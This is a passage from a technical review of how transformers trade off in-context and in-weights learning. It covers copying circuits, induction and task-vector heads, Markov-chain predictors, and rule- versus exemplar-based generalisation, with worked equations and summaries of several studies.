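&+ \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so an error in any vector affects the whole product. The first bracketed expression measures how badly copying works, and the factor after it measures how badly the hybrid works. Because the model multiplies them, success at either strategy reduces the loss. The constant $\mu$ stops the first factor from reaching zero, which makes copying slightly worse. The last term penalises a network for keeping both $a$ and $d$. In the simulations, $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.1. The vector $d$ had 160 entries and the others had 20 each, which made the hybrid slower to learn.

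The reason copying fades is easier to see if each vector is a single number with a correct value of 1, and the shared parts are already correct. The loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \left((1-a)^2+\mu\right)(1-d)^2+\alpha a^2d^2.$$

With perfect copying and no hybrid ($a=1$, $d=0$), the loss is $\mu$, or 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $-2\mu$ at this point, so training increases $d$. As $d$ grows, the competition term pushes $a$ down, until the network reaches $a=0$ and $d=1$, where the loss is zero. If $\mu$ is zero, perfect copying has zero loss and zero slope, so training does not move the network away from it.

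The full model behaved the same way in most of 12 simulations with different starting values, although in some the vectors never got past the initial plateau. In the model, the hybrid also got slightly worse for a brief period just as copying became nearly perfect, then improved again. The researchers had not looked for this effect, but when they went back to the transformer's training curves, they found a similar dip in the hybrid there.

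This agreement is encouraging but limited. The researchers did not derive the loss from the transformer's equations. They chose one with shared parts, competition and a small disadvantage for copying, so it was bound to produce something like the behaviour they had already seen. A better test is whether the model predicts the result of a new experiment.

### Making copying last

According to the model, copying should persist if it is both faster to learn than the hybrid and just as accurate in the long run. Copying was already faster to learn, but the researchers suspected that it was less accurate because the drawing of X in the context usually differs from the drawing in the query, whereas the label 24 is always the same. They therefore trained a network on sequences in which the two drawings of X were identical. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training set, so memorising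 was no easier than before.

Copying now persisted, and the Flip score rose to 100 per cent and stayed there. The researchers repeated the experiment on a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, using eight pairs in each context, and again saw no sign of a decline. The result for this larger network is less conclusive, because ICL fades much more slowly in networks of that size and did not fade completely even in the comparison run with different drawings.

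Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, independently found that exact copies of the query image in the context made ICL stronger and less transient on Omniglot, and that a single copy was enough. On three sets of more complex images, including photographs of everyday objects and pictures of textures, their networks learned in context only if the training sequences contained exact copies.

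Bratulić and colleagues instead argue that previous-token attention and matching depend on each other, and that identical images let previous-token heads form by making matching trivial. Their explanation concerns how quickly copying develops, while the model of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues concerns how well it eventually works. Identical images improve both, so the experiments do not show whether speed or eventual performance matters more for persistence. If copying leaves almost no error early on, the hybrid might simply take much longer to replace it.

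Nguyen and Reddy also used identical items, but copying still faded when they penalised the attention head. This penalty puts copying at a disadvantage even when it is perfectly accurate, so the result is compatible with the idea that copying persists only if it has no disadvantage.

### What the Flip score leaves out

The Flip score compares only two of the 12,800 labels. If the network gave label 25 a probability of 0.02, label 24 a probability of 0.01 and an unrelated label 0.90, the trial would count as evidence of copying. This concern is realistic because some of Stephanie Chan and colleagues' networks often preferred labels from outside the context on the ICL test. It is partly eased by the longer run of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, in which the network reliably chose the right label from all 12,800 on CIWL trials. But those trials involve no conflict between a matching character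 and a stored label, and answers that fit neither strategy are most likely to be informative when the two strategies are balanced.

The mechanism suggests that third answers should be rare, because second-layer heads mainly copy labels from the context and the direct path adds only a little support for others. An experimenter could check this by recording the total probability of labels outside the context. Ku and colleagues combined two errors in their score, and reporting them separately would also reveal third answers, which would make both errors large.

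An average Flip score near 50 per cent is also ambiguous, since the network might give the two labels similar probabilities for every character or firmly follow the context for half of them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues report some data on individual sequences, but these concern attention rather than answers. At the end of training, the second-layer heads looked almost identical on average, each putting about 80 per cent of its attention on the right label, but two heads could differ considerably on individual sequences.

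The researchers think the heads divide the task in a complicated way. When they left only one head active and made its attention more selective, that head performed better. When they made the same change with all heads active, the network often performed worse. This can happen if heads compensate for one another's errors. Suppose one head favours the wrong label by 1 and another favours the right one by 1.5. Making the first head more selective might double its error to 2, and the network would then choose the wrong label.

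They suggest, on evidence they describe as preliminary, that the heads store the associations in superposition, meaning that many associations overlap in the same few dimensions. The network has to store 12,800 of them in eight heads with eight dimensions each. If they are right, some associations are probably stronger than others, and the network would switch to the hybrid earlier for some characters than for others. The average would then decline smoothly even if the switch for each character were abrupt.

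Recording the difference between the logits of 25 and 24 for each character at several points during the decline would show whether this happens. Even if some characters had switched and others had not, that would not imply two separate circuits, because a single attention step could produce the same mixture.

### Related changes in language models

Attention heads in language models also seem to change their function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that produce task vectors, which they call function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A task vector is an internal summary of the context that later layers use to select which learned task to carry out. For example, if a prompt lists pairs of opposites and ends with "hot", the context establishes the task, but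 the answer "cold" may have to come from the weights.

To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt measured each head's attention on repeated random tokens, following Olsson and colleagues' definition. To find task-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

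The two sets of heads overlapped little. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both measures, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the measures were correlated. Task-vector heads typically had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads typically ranked in the same range on the task-vector measure.

This correlation affected the results of ablation experiments. Removing induction heads reduced the models' accuracy on tasks defined by ten examples, which seemed to confirm that these heads carry out ICL. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that also ranked high as task-vector heads, removing the other induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing task-vector heads that were not also induction heads still reduced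 accuracy substantially.

Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, the improvement in predicting ordinary text between the 50th and the 500th token. In most of the larger models, each set of heads therefore mattered more than the other for one of the two measures, though the difference on ordinary text shrank as models grew. This suggests that "in-context learning" covers at least two abilities that depend on partly different heads. The results are not direct evidence about conflicts between context and weights, because the prompts did not contradict anything the models had learned.

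Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and task-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later task-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their task-vector scores rose. They found no heads that shifted from high task-vector scores to high induction scores.

They offer two explanations. Induction heads may be an early, simpler version of task-vector heads, or the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They find the second harder to reconcile with the importance of task-vector heads that have low induction scores. However, some of those heads never had high induction scores, which the first explanation doesn't fully account for.

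The similarity to the character network is suggestive, because in both cases heads that first take part in copying later take part in a strategy that relies more on stored knowledge. But accuracy on tasks defined by examples kept rising in the Pythia models, whereas the character network lost its ability to copy. The induction score also can't show whether a head itself has changed, because it measures where the head attends, which depends partly on the output of earlier layers. The second-layer heads of the character network would have lost their induction scores too, even though their function hardly changed.

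Other heads in the Pythia models kept high induction scores, so earlier layers must still have supplied information about preceding tokens. This makes it more likely that the task-vector heads themselves changed, but different heads may read from different earlier ones. Exchanging layers between saved copies of a model, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did, could show whether the later task-vector heads still copy when given their input from early in training.

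## Memorised and inferred rules in next-symbol prediction

A transformer that predicts the next symbol in a sequence can rely on what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or on what usually followed it in training. Several groups have trained small networks on such tasks and traced the circuits behind both strategies. These tasks have an advantage over the swapped-label test because the network outputs a probability for every symbol, and an experimenter can calculate exactly what each strategy would predict.

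### Copying and recall in the simplest case

In the sequence A B G H A B G, the symbols come in pairs, and the next symbol should be H because H followed G earlier. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* analyses this task in a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. The network can memorise the usual partner of a common symbol. Rare symbols have no usual partner and each appears in only one sequence, so the network can predict what follows them only from the context.

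Musat and colleagues prove that training can change this network's attention and output weights along only 28 directions, if the weights start as combinations of those directions. The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping two common pairs throughout the data does not change its statistics, so an average training step strengthens all memorised pairs equally. A single number can therefore describe how well the network has memorised its pairs, however many there are.

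Learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. Three of them form an induction head, and the fourth is a memorised map that raises the logit of the query's usual partner. In ablation experiments, the induction head alone produced in-context learning (ICL) and the memorised map alone produced in-weights learning (IWL), so the network has two routes.

This network adds the two routes' contributions to the logits, and no component compares their answers or chooses between them. Suppose the context pairs G with H, but G's usual partner is J. If the induction head adds 8 to the logit of H and the memorised map adds 6 to the logit of J, the network favours H over J by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

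The two routes still affect each other during training. The memorised map developed first, since it requires only one quantity to grow, whereas copying requires three that depend on one another. Once the map gives the right answer to a query, almost no error remains on that query to train the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common-token queries whose partner in the context is not the usual one. The gradient that trains copying then shrinks by a factor of

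$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 10 per cent, the factor is 0.19. If every token is common and always has its usual partner, the factor is zero and copying never develops. Burstiness increases the gradient, since repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context multiplies it by about $b$.

The routes here compete to correct the same error, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, and not for space or components. The analysis could hardly have found competition for space, because Musat and colleagues assume that each head writes into its own part of the residual stream without interference.

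They did find competition for components when they added a third layer. The network could then form an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and the starting weights determined which one developed. A small change in those weights could switch the outcome abruptly between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others. The change was more gradual between the two circuits that begin in layer 1, which share the head that attends to the preceding token. Circuits that use the same part for the same purpose can apparently support each other, as copying and the hybrid strategy did in the second layer of the Omniglot network.

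### When to trust a copied character

*Birth of a Transformer* studied an earlier version of this task, with 65 characters. Most characters in a sequence followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare's plays, but each of a few "trigger" characters always preceded the same character, chosen for that sequence. If M came after the trigger Q once, it came after every Q in that sequence.

The network learned the general letter statistics first and the induction head later. When the trigger characters stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer transformer. The two-layer transformer's induction head responded only to those triggers, so the copying circuit also contained memorised information about when to copy.

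When the triggers changed from one sequence to the next, the head responded to every repeated character, and the network had to either use or ignore the character the head retrieved. Bietti and colleagues report that the network often used the retrieved character when the general statistics made that character unlikely.

This rule is sensible, but adding a constant to the retrieved character's logit would not produce it. Suppose one character in ten is a trigger, every character is equally likely to follow a trigger, and Q has appeared once before, followed by M. If M ordinarily follows Q only once in 1,000 times, then Q is probably a trigger, and the ideal probability of M is 0.63. If M ordinarily follows Q 30 per cent of the time, its earlier appearance is almost no evidence that Q is a trigger, and the ideal probability is still about 0.30. A constant large enough to give 0.63 in the rare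 case would give more than 0.99 in the common one. The network would need to use its stored statistics to adjust how much weight it gives the context, as well as to supply a competing answer. Bietti and colleagues' observation suggests that it did something like this, though they do not identify the components responsible.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy used chains with ten symbols, each defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew $K$ tables at random before training and generated each training sequence, of up to 256 symbols, from one of these tables. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP.

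They compared the network's predictions with four reference predictors.

| Predictor | What it takes from the context | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each symbol has appeared | Those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | How often each symbol has followed the current one | Those frequencies |
| 1-Mem | Symbol frequencies, to identify the chain | The chain's stored probabilities |
| 2-Mem | Pairs of neighbouring symbols, to identify the chain | The chain's stored probabilities |

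The 2-Gen predictor adds one to every count so that no probability is zero. If A has appeared 20 times and B followed it 12 times, 2-Gen gives B a probability of $(12+1)/(20+10) = 0.43$. The 2-Mem predictor works out how likely each of the $K$ stored chains is to have produced the sequence, then averages their tables, weighted by those likelihoods. With 128 chains, 2-Mem's predictions were close to their best after about 100 symbols, whereas 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to become comparable.

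All four predictors use the context, but the memorising ones use it to recognise a chain and take that chain's probabilities from the weights. The contrast is therefore not simply between ICL and IWL. A sequence from a chain absent from training works as a conflict trial, because the counting predictors estimate the new chain's probabilities while the memorising predictors use those of the stored chains that most resemble it.

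To measure how closely the network matched each predictor, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the predictor's distribution $p$ and the network's distribution $q$ are the same. They averaged it over all positions in the sequences and gave equal weight to training chains and new chains. The new chains are essential, since in a long sequence from a training chain both 2-Gen and 2-Mem approach the true probabilities.

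For most of training, the network closely matched one of the four predictors. It always started with 1-Gen. With few training chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it moved to 2-Gen and later drifted towards 2-Mem, so its ability to predict new chains was temporary. Park, Lubana and colleagues had earlier reported the same pattern in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024).

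### A circuit that counts and a circuit that recognises

To trace the circuits, the researchers treated the network as 23 connections between components and ablated each in turn. They then kept the connections that mattered most, removed the rest at once, and checked whether the reduced network still behaved like the original.

The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head that averages the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If B followed A three times and C followed it once, the average for A is three parts B and one part C. The last MLP turns these proportions into a prediction.

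The first layer of the 2-Mem circuit also attends to the preceding symbol, so each position contains information about a pair of neighbours. The first MLP turns each pair $(s_{i-1}, s_i)$ into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, whatever the current symbol is. The result is a task vector, a summary that identifies the chain. The second MLP, written as $\psi$, combines this vector with the current symbol $s_n$ to produce the prediction:

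$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first MLP is necessary because attention alone would lose the information about which symbol follows which when it averaged the pairs. The repeating sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain equal numbers of A and B, but A never follows itself in the first. If each pair is encoded as the sum of one vector for the earlier symbol and another for the later symbol, both sequences have almost the same average. An MLP can give the pair AB its own vector, which makes the averages differ.

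### Transplanting the task vector

Gibson and colleagues used patching to test the role of the task vector. They ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from chain Q and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the network on a sequence from chain P, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The patched network applied Q's probabilities to the current symbol in P's sequence. For example, when B was likely after A in P but unlikely in Q, the network gave B a low probability after A.

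This is stronger evidence than a match between predictions, because it identifies a place in the network where changing the summary changes the rule while the current symbol stays the same. A similar patch worked in networks that used 1-Mem, where the summary forms in the first attention layer.

The patch alone does not show that the probabilities come from the weights, because the vector might contain Q's pair frequencies, which the second MLP would only need to read out. The researchers therefore trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or its pair statistics from the vector. The task vectors contained no more information about the statistics than vectors optimised only to identify chains. When $K$ was small enough for the width of the network, the task vectors contained more information about the chain's identity than vectors optimised to represent the statistics.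 This supports the view that the context selects a chain and the second MLP supplies its table.

The evidence for separate circuits has a gap, however. The researchers traced the 2-Gen circuit in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the 2-Mem circuit in one trained on 32. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the simple 2-Mem circuit did not reproduce the behaviour well without many more connections. Patching still worked in these networks, so the task vector remained important, but other parts contributed too. Networks trained on 128 chains are among those that generalise first and memorise later, so they are the most informative about whether one circuit replaces the other or grows out of it.

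### A race between strategies near 94 chains

Networks began to develop an induction head when the number of training chains reached about 94. When the researchers trained 64 networks with different starting weights on 94 chains, all but a few either developed the induction head early or had not developed it after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race, much as Nguyen and Reddy did for their network. Below the threshold, 1-Mem develops first and removes much of the error that would otherwise train the induction head.

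Slight regularities in the sequences affect how soon the induction head develops. As in Reddy's network, its steps are of little use on their own, so a network could remain stuck with 1-Gen. In a simplified model, the researchers found a statistical bias that favours each step. For example, a chain returns to the symbol before the current one about 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. This makes attention to the preceding symbol useful even before the induction head exists. When the researchers replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random one, this attention grew much more slowly at first.

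The researchers tested the race directly with two interventions. In the first, they cut the gradient for the first layer's attention to the preceding symbol to a tenth, without changing the forward pass. This slowed the induction head's growth and roughly doubled the threshold. In the second, they gave the second MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain. This sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold. Further checks confirmed that each intervention mainly affected what it was meant to.

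Slowing the attention to the preceding symbol had the smaller effect, but it is better evidence about speed because the slowed network could still reach all the same solutions. Supplying the chain's identity changes what the network can eventually achieve as well as how fast it learns, because it makes memorising more accurate than any finite context would allow. Slowing the attention was selective only because the early competitor was 1-Mem, which doesn't use that attention. The 2-Mem circuit does, so the same intervention should slow it too.

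### The gate equation

To explain how a small lead can decide the race, the researchers write the prediction as a mixture of two circuits:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_a$ and $\hat{\pi}_b$ are the probabilities that the circuits give to the symbol that actually comes next, and the gate $\vartheta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of circuit $a$. The loss is $-\ln\hat{\pi}$, so training changes the gate at a rate proportional to

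$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\vartheta} = \frac{\hat{\pi}_a-\hat{\pi}_b}{\hat{\pi}}.$$

The gate therefore moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also determines how much each circuit learns, because the gradient for circuit $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$ and the gradient for circuit $b$ by $1-\vartheta$. Suppose $\vartheta$ is 0.9, $\hat{\pi}_a$ is 0.6 and $\hat{\pi}_b$ is 0.2. The mixture gives 0.56, and the gate moves further towards $a$. A small increase in $\hat{\pi}_a$ would reduce the loss nine times as much as an equal increase in $\hat{\pi}_b$, so training mostly improves $a$. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, it can settle on the circuit that leads early, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

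The equation accounts for the sharp threshold, but the threshold is weak evidence for a gate, because Nguyen and Reddy's model produces the same kind of all-or-nothing outcome by adding logits. Gibson and colleagues offer the mixture as an intuitive picture. They did not identify a component that holds $\vartheta$ or test whether the network's outputs during a transition were averages of two predictions.

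The argument also assumes that the two circuits have different parameters, but in this network both depend on the single head in the first layer. That head has to spread its attention over the whole sequence for 1-Mem and concentrate on the preceding symbol for 2-Gen. It cannot do both at once, which might partly explain why networks near the threshold go one way or the other. If so, slowing the shift towards the preceding symbol would favour 1-Mem for this reason too, so the intervention does not distinguish competition for a shared component from competition to correct the same error.

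### A second threshold near 7,000

Above 94 chains, a network that has learned 2-Gen may still turn to 2-Mem later, because 2-Mem predicts the training chains better. The delay grew with the number of chains roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2},$$

with $K_2^*$ at about 7,000. Leaving aside a small correction in the fit, a network would take nine times as long to turn to memorising with 5,000 chains as with 1,000. Above 7,000 it would never do so.

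Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to capacity. They built a smaller model of the 2-Mem circuit, in which the first MLP received neighbouring pairs directly and a plain average replaced the second attention layer. They then varied its parts and measured how many chains it could handle before memorising stopped giving a lower loss than 2-Gen. Adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference. Removing one from the second MLP cut the number of chains about tenfold, and lengthening the task vectors increased it steeply. In this model, recognising a chain is therefore comparatively easy, and the hard part is retrieving the right table from a large collection.

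The threshold is still an extrapolation. The researchers point out that a network's loss keeps falling slowly, so one that seems to have settled on 2-Gen may still turn to memorising later. By a second estimate, the share of chains that networks memorise would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. The smaller model also trained for a fixed number of steps, so its limit may partly reflect training time.

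### Shared parts and interchangeable strategies

The circuits for 2-Gen and 2-Mem compute different things but share many parts. Both need the first layer to attend to the preceding symbol, so removing that attention would disable both strategies. Both also pass pairs through the first MLP and use the same head in the second layer, which attends selectively to matching positions in one case and evenly to the whole sequence in the other.

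When the Omniglot network switched from copying to the hybrid strategy, its first layer changed while its second stayed much the same. By contrast, when a network here moves from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, its first layer keeps attending to the preceding symbol while its second layer's attention spreads out. In both cases, the new strategy reuses some of the old one's components, so the strategies are easier to separate than the routes.

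The task-vector circuit can also generalise. The smaller model has no induction head, but it approached the accuracy of 2-Gen on new chains when the training chains were sufficiently diverse and the task vector had about 100 dimensions or more, matching the 100 transition probabilities in a chain. The full transformer did the same when the researchers forced its second layer to attend evenly to all positions and made its residual stream wide enough. This modified transformer still went through all four strategies.

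An experimenter cannot infer that a network contains an induction head just because it predicts new chains well, or that it has memorised its answers just because it contains a task vector. The same circuit can select a stored table or carry the statistics of a new one, depending on its size and training data. The usual division, in which induction heads generalise and task vectors memorise, therefore results from particular training conditions and is not necessary.

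### Behaviour as a weighted average

Park and colleagues had already described the behaviour of networks trained on Markov chains as a weighted combination of the four strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues developed the idea for two predictors, a memorising one, $M$, and a generalising one, $G$:

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + \bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

One of their three tasks is a simplified version of Park and colleagues' task. The network sees balls drawn from one of $D$ urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The order of the balls doesn't matter, so the generalising predictor only has to count them, while the memorising predictor works out which of the training urns they came from.

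The weight depends on

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the predictors' complexity. The researchers estimated them by writing each predictor as a program with its data and recording the smallest size to which standard compression software could reduce it. Storing more urns makes the memorising predictor larger. At $\eta = 0$ the predictors count equally, and at $\eta = 3$ the memorising one has a weight of 0.95.

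As in Carroll and colleagues' account, simplicity counts for more early in training and accuracy later. The switch to memorising should occur when

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that this time would grow faster than the number of tasks, and found that it did. However, the last two switches they observed came later than the formula implied.

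They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs. Across experiments with different context lengths, task sizes and MLP widths, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in linear regression and agreed with the network 92 per cent of the time in a classification task. For the urns, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. The weight on memorising tracked the networks' shift from one predictor to the other, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks.

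The fit is impressive for a model with three parameters, but it does not show that networks average two finished predictions. Suppose the memorising predictor assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three types of ball, and the generalising one assigns 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Averaging the probabilities equally yields 0.500, 0.350 and 0.150, while averaging the logits equally yields 0.501, 0.354 and 0.145. A rank correlation cannot distinguish the two results because their order is the same. The two averaging methods would differ more on unfamiliar tasks, where the predictors disagree strongly, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to sequences from training tasks and describe testing unfamiliar tasks as an important next step.

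Their formula suggests another reason generalisation might persist, even without a fixed limit on capacity. If there are so many tasks that memorising gives almost no advantage, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the switch to memorising is delayed indefinitely. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly towards memorising. Wider MLPs memorised more. This could mean that they have more room for stored tasks, as Gibson and colleagues' account would suggest, or that they have a weaker bias against complex solutions, as Wurgaft and colleagues propose.

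A single weight per network leaves out differences between tasks, because it assigns the same share of memorising to every chain, whether or not the network has memorised it. Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on more than about 256 chains had memorised only some of them. The networks predicted better than counting would allow only on sequences from the memorised chains.

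## Different generalisation from the same facts in context and in weights

If a transformer generalises differently from the same facts depending on whether they are in its context or its weights, that suggests it processes the two sources of information differently. A single computation that treated both sources alike should extend the facts to new cases in the same way.

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan and colleagues tested this with items that have two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. They gave the network AX and AW with the label 0 and BW with the label 1, then had it label BX, a new combination.

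The first feature alone predicts every label, so a network that follows the simplest rule (A means 0, B means 1) gives BX the label 1. A network that compares BX with whole examples should give the two labels equally often, because BX shares X with AX, labelled 0, and B with BW, labelled 1. Psychologists call the first pattern rule-based generalisation and the second exemplar-based.

### The partial-exposure test

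The test comes from Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They compared three training sets, each followed by a test on BX.

| Condition | Training items | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | AX 0, BW 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Zero shot | AW 0, BW 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial exposure | AX 0, AW 0, BW 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

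The cue-conflict condition shows whether a learner finds one feature easier than the other, since both predict the label equally well. The partial-exposure condition differs from the zero-shot condition only by adding AX. The rule already gives AX the right label, so adding it should not affect a rule-based learner, but it pushes an exemplar-based learner towards answering 0 on BX. Dasgupta and colleagues measured exemplar bias as accuracy on BX in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy in the partial-exposure condition. They regard the two styles as ends of a continuum, depending on how many features a learner uses.

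They checked the measure on models when they already knew how those models generalised. A linear classifier scored zero, and a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training items, scored high. Small feedforward networks scored in between.

### Opposite results from weights and context

Chan and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, with some random variation, so neither feature was easier to learn. Every sequence contained 12 labelled items and a query.

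To test generalisation from weights, they trained the network on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels and filled the context with items that didn't help with the query. To test generalisation from context, they first trained a network on sequences in which the items and labels changed every time and the query belonged to one of three classes in the context. This training teaches the network to use the context without favouring either style of generalisation, because the query always matches an example completely. They then put AX, AW and BW in the context and gave the network BX as the query.

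In all ten training runs, the networks always followed the rule when they generalised from weights. When they generalised from context, they gave the labels of AX and BW about equally often. They were not guessing, because a guessing network would also have chosen the third label that appeared in the context.

The even split does not show how the network compares items. BW appeared twice as often as AX or AW so that the two labels were equally common. A network that added up matches would have favoured BW's label, which had twice as many. Chan and colleagues saw the same pattern with and without the repetition, so the network was probably not counting matches. They report only how often each label came out, so the even split may be an average of confident but opposite answers.

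### Either style from either source

The same architecture can learn to follow the rule in context. Chan and colleagues trained it on partial-exposure sequences in which the correct label for BX was always the same as the label for BW. The items and labels changed between sequences, so the network could not memorise the answers. It then followed the rule on new sequences. Because the network was trained on the same task used to test it, this result does not show that ordinary data would produce rule-based generalisation in context.

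Language models provide some evidence that training on ordinary data can lead to rule-based generalisation from context. Chan and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion parameters prompts stating that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", then asked what a blue triangle is. Colour predicted the label in these prompts, so the rule-based answer was "fep". In other prompts, the red square was "fep", so shape predicted the label and the rule-based answer was "hib".

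The model might simply prefer one feature, so the researchers compared these answers with a control prompt that left out the red square. A red square has nothing in common with a blue triangle, so leaving it out should not affect a model that relies only on similarity. The 70-billion-parameter model preferred colour in the control. Adding the red square made it more likely to follow whichever feature was predictive, so it was partly rule-based. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and almost absent at 1 billion.

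A preference for the more common label cannot explain this result, because the rule-based answer was always the less common label in the prompt. But model size may not be the cause either, because the networks in Chan and colleagues' own experiments did not become more rule-based when they added layers, attention heads or classes. They suggest that large models learn to generalise this way from language, which has many rule-like patterns.

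Their language-model results cover only in-context learning, because testing in-weights learning (IWL) would have required controlling the training data and retraining the models. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns, as in "sad" and "sadness", a skill it must have acquired in training. They conclude that it relies on similarity to stored examples rather than on rules.

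Dasgupta and colleagues also found exemplar-based generalisation from weights in networks other than transformers. They trained image networks to tell whether a face was male and tested them on blond men. One small network was right about 75 per cent of the time when its training data contained no blond people, but only 60 per cent when the data included blond women. A recurrent network that judged film reviews showed a larger drop, from 84 to 30 per cent. Part of that drop reflects a preference for the irrelevant feature, the word "film", which was easier to learn than sentiment. In the face experiments, some exemplar bias remained after the researchers allowed for such preferences.

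So neither context nor weights is tied to one style of generalisation. Chan and colleagues found a difference between two ways of training a small transformer on a particular kind of item.

### Reversing a fact

Language models seem to reverse a fact more reliably when it is in the prompt than when they learned it in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on descriptions followed by fictional names, produced the right name for 99.9 per cent of the descriptions but never the right description for a name. When the statement was in the prompt, a model of the same size reversed it correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. However, the prompt also contained three solved examples of reversal, which the fine-tuned model did not have.

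Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a closer comparison. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the same facts in its context. (For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts made the model worse.)

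On the fictional celebrities, the model was almost always right with the facts in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The test offered four names, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, and doing much worse than that suggests a systematic error. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to predict during training. The correct names had only appeared before their descriptions, so the model had never had to produce them in response to anything.

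Context also helped with syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning, the model scored above chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble common word patterns, but it did much better with the statements in context.

The advantage was smaller on a dataset of 110 related categories with invented names, where the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the fact about wings helps it infer that eagles are birds. When the model had learned only one fact about a category, the context hardly helped. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the data in context than after fine-tuning.

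These results can be reconciled with the partial-exposure experiments, in which the rule-based answers came from the weights, because "rule" means something different in each case. The partial-exposure rule picks out one relevant feature, which training on many labelled items can teach directly, whereas reversing a fact requires using it in a way that training never rewarded. A network could be good at the first and bad at the second even if it stores information the same way in both cases.

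### Comparing both sources in one network

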